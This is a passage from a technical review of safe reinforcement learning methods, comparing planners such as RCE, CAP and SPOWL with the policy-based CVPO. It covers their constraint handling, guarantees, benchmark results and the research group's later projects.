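$$\kappa \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \kappa + \alpha\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big).$$

The agent becomes more cautious if the real cost was above the limit $d$ and less cautious if it was below. The rule has the same form as the Lagrangian update, but it adjusts how pessimistic the predictions are instead of the penalty for a violation. Like the Lagrangian update, it may not make a correction until a violation has been measured. The proof no longer applies, because the tuned margin isn't guaranteed to cover the model's error.

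The tuned margin still worked well on 100 random grids. Ma and colleagues report that none of CAP's 30 successive policies exceeded the cost limit on any grid. With no margin, an average of 10 of the 30 policies exceeded the limit, though the final policies were safe on average. The report of zero violations is hard to reconcile with their appendix, where they suggest that the return in the first round was unusually high because CAP may begin with a policy that breaks the constraint.

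They then tested two problems too large for the proof to cover. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot had to keep its total speed cost within 152 per episode. In Car-Racing, an agent drove using images as input and was never supposed to skid. The last column for each task shows how many training episodes broke the limit, out of 100 for HalfCheetah and 200 for Car-Racing.

| Margin | HalfCheetah: return | Cost (limit 152) | Episodes over limit | Car-Racing: return | Cost (limit 0) | Episodes over limit |
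|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None ($\kappa = 0$) | 1,588 | 198.1 | 80 | 26.9 | 9.3 | 184 |
| Fixed at $\kappa = 10$ | −36.5 | 5.4 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 52 |
| Adaptive | 1,456 | 144.3 | 1.7 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93.3 |

A large fixed margin kept the agent from learning the task, and omitting the margin led to frequent violations. The adaptive margin avoided both problems on HalfCheetah, but almost half of the Car-Racing episodes still included a skid.

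Ma and colleagues describe the version without a margin as the method that Liu and colleagues introduced, but the pseudocode in Ma and colleagues' appendix uses expected cost to evaluate plans and CCE's rule to fill the elite set. In Car-Racing, the planner has only one dynamics model, so it can't take a worst case over an ensemble. These results are therefore weaker evidence against RCE than that description implies.

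The ablation shows that selecting feasible plans by expected cost is not enough to prevent violations when the model is inaccurate. It is still unknown whether RCE's use of the worst-case cost would have prevented them. OmniSafe's benchmark compares CAP with a version of RCE that retains the worst-case cost. CAP met the cost limit on both tasks, but on Point Goal 1 its reward was less than half of RCE's and varied greatly between runs.

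### Falling back on a learned policy

Another weakness is that a planner may have no trustworthy plan to carry out. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) addresses this with SPOWL, a method that learns a policy alongside its models and uses it as a fallback.

They criticize RCE for having no memory, which makes it ineffective in tasks where the agent must remember what it can no longer observe. The criticism is fair when a robot's sensors can no longer detect a hazard, but it matters less in Liu and colleagues' experiments, where the robot received object coordinates. SPOWL has the same limitation because it encodes only the current observation.

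SPOWL plans three steps ahead. For each step it takes the highest cost that any of several cost models predicts, and it then adds a learned estimate of the cost after the plan ends. This addresses two weaknesses of RCE, which relies on a single cost classifier and ignores everything after its eighth step. But SPOWL uses only one dynamics model, so it cannot check whether models disagree about future states, as RCE does.

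Instead of a fixed cost limit for plans, SPOWL compares them with the learned policy:

1. It simulates a set of action sequences from the policy and computes their average predicted reward and cost.
2. It keeps candidate plans that are at least as rewarding and no more costly than those averages. If there are none, it keeps the policy's own sequences.
3. After several rounds of refinement, it compares the first planned action with the policy's action, using long-term estimates of reward and cost.
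4. It carries out the planned action only if that action is at least as good on both estimates. Otherwise it carries out the policy's action.

SPOWL's planner supplied more than 60% of the actions in most of the reported comparisons. SPOWL can also fall back on its policy, and RCE has no comparable fallback. But the fallback is only as safe as the policy, which is still poor early in training.

Latyshev and colleagues also tested when it helps to use the worst case over several networks' cost estimates. When they trained the long-term cost estimates on the maximum, the estimates became too high and performance fell. The minimum made the estimates too low and led to dangerous violations, so they chose the average. Using the maximum to train the policy generally made the agent safer than using the average, but on Point Goal 2 and an object-pushing task it reduced reward without improving safety.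 Assuming the worst at each step may be useful in a short plan, but the pessimism can compound in long-term estimates because each estimate becomes part of the target for the next.

After 5 million steps, SPOWL had a cost of 1.5 per episode on Point Goal 1, 4.8 on Point Goal 2 and 1.0 on Car Goal 1. Its rewards on Point Goal 1 and Car Goal 1 were close to those of an unconstrained planner, but its reward on Point Goal 2 was half the planner's. Latyshev and colleagues did not run RCE, and their test was harder than the one used for RCE because they gave all methods lidar readings.

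An agent could reach low cost by the end of training and still commit many violations along the way. SPOWL averaged a cost of 13 per 1,000 steps over all its training on Point Goal 1, or more than 66,000 in total. RCE averaged 1.6 per 1,000 over its first 10,000 steps, although with easier inputs and in a modified environment. Latyshev and colleagues name violations early in training as the main problem they still want to solve.

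## From planning to learned policies: CVPO and the lab's later research

The lab switched from planning to learned policies in 2022, when Liu, Cen and colleagues introduced CVPO in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. CVPO trains a policy and uses neither a dynamics model nor a planner. Before CVPO, the lab published one more planner, which already departed from RCE.

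### A planner for changing environments

*Context-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Environments* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) kept model predictive control and cross-entropy search, but let the dynamics change from one episode to the next. In the paper's example, a healthcare robot must bring medicine to patients without touching them, although every patient moves differently. The method, CASRL, predicts the next state with a fixed prior model, trained for instance in a simulator, then corrects the prediction with a learned model that uses what has happened so far in the episode.

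Baiming Chen, Zuxin Liu and Ding Zhao had all worked on RCE, but three months later, in CASRL, they returned to subtracting a large penalty from the reward, which the RCE paper had argued against. CASRL ranks plans by conditional value at risk, the average score over the worst fraction of simulated outcomes, which is less pessimistic than using the worst case, as RCE does. It assumes that the agent knows in advance which states are safe, so the agent only has to learn the dynamics. Because the learned correction to the prior model is unreliable early in training, CASRL also penalizes any plan that the prior model alone predicts to be unsafe. Chen and colleagues report that CASRL was safer and more robust than existing methods.

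*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names CASRL as one of the closest earlier methods and goes further by forecasting how the environment will change.

### What CVPO kept and what it dropped

CVPO has the same first author and supervisor as RCE. The setting is also much the same, with an agent that learns only by interacting with its environment and receiving signals of constraint violations, but most of the method is different.

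| | RCE (2020) | CVPO (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent learns | Ensemble of dynamics models, cost classifier | Policy, reward critic, cost critic |
| How it picks an action | Searches up to 4,000 plans | Draws one from the policy |
| How far ahead it looks | Eight steps | No fixed end, with later steps discounted |
| Constraint | Zero predicted cost at each planned step | Expected total cost within a limit |
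| If nothing is feasible | Favors the least costly plans | Raises the penalty on cost without bound |

A critic is a neural network that estimates the total future reward or cost after an action. CVPO has one critic for cost and no term for that critic's uncertainty, so it has no equivalent of the worst-case check over an ensemble that gave RCE the "robust" in its name.

Liu, Cen and colleagues cite the 2020 paper once, in a list of works on neural network policies, and do not present CVPO as its successor. The idea that CVPO developed from the earlier work is therefore an inference, but it has some support. In 2020 Liu and colleagues wanted a cost model that accounts for costs further ahead, and CVPO's cost critic does this. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation 100 steps away still counts for 37% of its full weight, whereas it falls beyond the horizon of RCE's planner.

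The two methods also improve their choices in a similar way. RCE samples plans, keeps the good and safe ones, and refits a Gaussian to them by maximum likelihood. CVPO samples actions, gives more weight to the good and safe ones, and refits its policy by weighted maximum likelihood. RCE discards its Gaussian after each decision, while CVPO trains a lasting policy that covers every state. However, Liu, Cen and colleagues compare CVPO to Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimization (MPO), a 2018 algorithm without safety constraints that already alternated the same two steps. CVPO may resemble RCE only because all these methods sample, reweight and refit.

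### Why Lagrangian training is unstable

CVPO addresses a weakness of Lagrangian methods, which adjust the penalty weight for violations, $\lambda$, while they train the policy. For any fixed policy, the best $\lambda$ is infinite if the cost is above the limit and zero if it is below. The target for gradient updates to $\lambda$ therefore jumps between extremes, and the result depends heavily on the step size. Each change in $\lambda$ also changes the policy's training objective.

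These methods are also hard to run off-policy, meaning on data that earlier versions of the policy collected. They need accurate estimates of the current policy's cost, which are harder to get from old data. Off-policy learning matters for safety because an agent that reuses old data can learn with fewer new violations.

Liu, Cen and colleagues avoid the tug-of-war by solving for $\lambda$ in a small separate problem that does not involve the policy network's parameters.

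### The two steps of CVPO

They suppose that the agent has succeeded and ask which feasible actions it most likely took, rather than which actions would maximize reward within the limit. They assume that the probability of success grows exponentially with a trajectory's reward, which leads to the exponential in the solution below. Expectation-maximization, the standard tool for such problems, alternates between an E-step and an M-step.

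Each round of training works as follows:

1. Run the current policy $\pi_i$ and add the results to a store of past experience.
2. Update the reward critic $Q_r$ and the cost critic $Q_c$.
3. Draw a batch of past states, sample several actions in each from $\pi_i$, and score them with both critics.
4. In the E-step, compute better probabilities $q$ for the sampled actions.
5. In the M-step, train the policy network to imitate $q$.

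The E-step solves

$$\max_q \; \mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim q}\big[Q_r(s,a)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim q}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big] \le d, \quad \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_i)\big] \le \delta_E.$$

Here $d$ is the cost limit, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $q$ has moved from the old policy. The last constraint is a trust region of size $\delta_E$.

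The critics' scores are fixed numbers at this stage, and the only unknowns are the probabilities. The objective is linear in them and the constraints are convex, so the problem has no misleading local optima. To solve it, give each action a net score $w_\lambda = Q_r - \lambda Q_c$, its reward minus the priced cost. The best $q$ multiplies the action's old probability by an exponential of that score:

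$$q \;\propto\; \pi_i \, e^{\,w_\lambda/\eta}.$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ again sets the price of cost. The second multiplier, $\eta$, is a temperature: a high value keeps $q$ close to the old policy, and a low one concentrates it on the best actions. Both come from minimizing a convex function of just two variables,

$$g(\eta,\lambda)=\lambda d+\eta\,\delta_E+\eta\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[\log \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_i}\, e^{\,w_\lambda/\eta}\big],$$

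which a standard solver can do. Liu, Cen and colleagues prove that the minimum is unique in most cases. One exception is when reward is exactly proportional to cost.

Suppose that the old policy chooses equally among three actions in some state, and that $\eta = 1$:

| Action | $Q_r$ | $Q_c$ | Old probability | New, $\lambda = 0$ | New, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1 | 0 | 33% | 9% | 47% |
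| Moderate | 2 | 1 | 33% | 24% | 47% |
| Reckless | 3 | 4 | 33% | 67% | 6% |

With $\lambda = 0$, the E-step ignores cost and favors the reckless action, so the expected cost is 2.9. Raising $\lambda$ to 1 cuts the expected cost to 0.72 and the expected reward from 2.6 to 1.6. If the cost limit were 1 and $\eta$ stayed at 1, the best $\lambda$ would be about 0.775, which brings the expected cost to the limit. A Lagrangian method would approach such a value by trial and error over many rounds of training, whereas CVPO computes it again in each round.

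The reckless action keeps some probability under any finite penalty, whereas RCE would exclude any plan with a predicted violation as long as at least one feasible plan remained.

The M-step is supervised learning. It adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to make the actions that $q$ favors more likely:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_s\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim q}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a|s)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\big]\le\delta.$$

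This second trust region, of size $\delta$, stops the network from overfitting to the current batch. When Liu, Cen and colleagues removed it, the agent failed to meet the cost limit on one task and earned less reward on two others.

### What the guarantees cover

The theory relies on a feasibility assumption called Slater's condition, which requires some distribution over actions to meet the cost limit while staying inside the E-step's trust region. If none does, the solver pushes $\lambda$ toward infinity and the agent concentrates on reducing cost. Liu, Cen and colleagues expect infeasibility to be rare in practice. It seems most likely at the start of training, when the policy may be far from safe.

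The M-step has no cost constraint, so the new policy can be less safe than the $q$ it imitates. If the old policy was within the limit, the new one satisfies

$$J_c(\pi_{i+1}) \le d+\frac{\big[(1-\gamma)+\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\big]\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ has the same meaning as in the bound for CPO. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an illustrative trust region of $\delta = 0.01$, the bound allows an excess of $1{,}500\,\epsilon$, slightly more than CPO's $1{,}400\,\epsilon$, so it is just as loose.

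A more useful result is that CVPO can recover from one bad update if the M-step's trust region is smaller than the E-step's. The old, feasible policy then stays within the E-step's trust region, so the next E-step still has a feasible solution. For Gaussian policies and small trust regions, making the M-step's region less than an eighth of the E-step's extends this to two bad updates in a row. Smaller steps also slow down learning.

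All of this assumes the cost critic is accurate. If it underestimates the danger of an action, the E-step can accept an unsafe distribution as feasible, much as RCE accepts an unsafe plan when its classifier misses a hazard. Liu, Cen and colleagues say that better estimating future violations remains an open problem.

### Fewer violations for the same reward

Liu, Cen and colleagues tested CVPO on five simulated tasks, with ten random seeds each. In one, a car earned reward for driving fast around a circle that extended beyond a safe zone. In two Goal tasks, one with a Point robot and one with a car, the robot had to reach the correct button without hitting obstacles or pressing a wrong one. Two Button tasks added moving obstacles. The robots sensed obstacles with simulated lidar, whereas the RCE experiments had used coordinates in place of lidar.

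CVPO reached the same reward as the baselines with 100 to 1,000 times fewer cumulative violations. Its reward was comparable to unconstrained TRPO's. CPO exceeded the cost limit on the Goal and Button tasks.

The large ratio comes from the comparison with on-policy methods, which learn only from fresh data, so it may be due mostly to CVPO's reuse of old data rather than its new way of handling constraints. The comparison with three off-policy Lagrangian methods that had the same critic networks is a better test of the constraint handling. CVPO also kept closer to the cost limit than these methods while earning high reward, but Liu, Cen and colleagues give only learning curves for this comparison, not a ratio.

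They also made the tasks easier to learn by shortening the episodes and, in the Goal tasks, fixing the positions of the buttons and obstacles, which Safety Gym normally changes every episode. A policy can partly memorize a fixed layout, so these results are weak evidence of how well it would do in new layouts. They expected CVPO to need much longer training in the original environments.

The experiments did not include a planner as a baseline, so they do not show whether CVPO is safer than RCE. The 2020 paper's objection to model-free methods still partly applies, because CVPO must incur real violations to train its cost critic, though it learns more from each one. CVPO also shifts computation from acting to training. Its policy acts without the search that RCE runs at every time step, but each E-step of training requires sampling many actions and calling the solver.

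### Does CVPO satisfy the constraint in every state?

Liu, Cen and colleagues also claim that CVPO satisfies constraints "state-wise, rather than in expectation". Their evidence is a box plot of episode costs over the last 20% of training, in which even the third quartile was below the limit.

That is good evidence of reliability across episodes, since it means about three quarters of the costs were within the limit. Up to a quarter may have exceeded it, and an episode's total cost cannot show whether the agent was safe in each state.

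They attribute the result to CVPO computing a separate $q$ for each state in a batch. But the E-step constrains the average cost over those states, so two states with expected costs of 0 and 2 together satisfy a limit of 1. An appendix describes a variant that would remove the averaging by solving for the multipliers separately in each state. Liu, Cen and colleagues preferred the batch version because the per-state one takes a lot of computation and is sensitive to errors in the critics. Even the per-state variant would limit only the *expected* cost from each state.

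Weiye Zhao, Feihan Li and colleagues at CMU's Intelligent Control Lab argue in *Absolute Policy Optimization* (2024) that existing methods either enforce state-wise constraints only in expectation or need strong assumptions to enforce them more strictly. This general criticism applies here.

### Safe reinforcement learning after CVPO

In the lab's next project, *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) studied an attacker who slightly alters a trained agent's observations to make it act unsafely. They found that alterations chosen to raise the agent's *reward* were as effective as the more obvious choice, alterations that raise its cost, and harder to notice because the agent still appears to do its job well. The reward attack works in tasks where the agent can earn more reward by breaking the constraint, for example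 by driving through a hazard to reach a goal sooner. Training the agent under attack made it safer, but they warn that this takes a lot of computation and may be unstable in complex problems.

RCE's ensemble would offer little protection here. It accounts for errors in predicting what happens next, but every network in it starts from the same observed state.

The lab then turned to offline learning, in which an agent trains on a fixed set of records and so commits no new violations before deployment. Liu and colleagues had suggested using historical unsafe data in 2020. Yihang Yao, a PhD student in the lab, summarizes the offline learning results on his home page. The Constrained Decision Transformer (2023) learns from such records and can adapt to new requirements without retraining. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) covers 38 tasks and comes with three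 code packages: DSRL for the datasets, OSRL for offline algorithms, and FSRL for algorithms that learn by interaction. FSRL's *Benchmarks* page reports results on two families of simulated tasks, averaged over three seeds. Researchers elsewhere still cite the datasets paper, as in *SGPC* (2026), which covers off-policy safe reinforcement learning.

Several later projects took up problems that RCE or CVPO had left open. CVPO requires the cost limit to be set before training, which makes it hard to reuse a policy where a different limit applies. This was one of the 2020 objections to Lagrangian methods. Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization (2023) trains a single policy that can adapt to different limits. *Feasibility Consistent Representation Learning for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) aims to improve estimates of the safety constraint, which Liu, Cen and colleagues had identified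 as a weakness of their critic. GradS (2024) adjusts the training gradients when an agent must satisfy several constraints at once.

The later research still included some planning. Zuxin Liu's publications on dblp include *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2024), written with Fan Yang, Wenxuan Zhou, Zhao and David Held. Learned models also returned in another role. RCE used its models to test an action before taking it, whereas OASIS (2024) uses a diffusion model, a type of generative model, to produce better training data for offline agents.

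The lab worked with Google DeepMind on *QuietPaw* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which trained four-legged robots to walk under limits on footstep noise, since the noise can disturb people in homes and hospitals. As with the tomatoes in the 2020 paper, this is a harm that a robot should avoid but can cause during training without serious consequences. Quieter robots are less agile, so the method allows different balances between quietness and agility.

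Much of the recent work by the CVPO researchers and their colleagues is about language models. Cen, CVPO's second author, now lists reinforcement learning for large foundation models among his main interests. Zhao co-authored *Tailored Primitive Initialization is the Secret Key to Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Zeng et al., 2026), which aims to make reinforcement learning more sample-efficient for reasoning language models. Zuxin Liu completed his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and joined Salesforce AI Research, where, according to Salesforce's *Zuxin Liu* page, he trains language models to act as agents and designs the software frameworks they run in.
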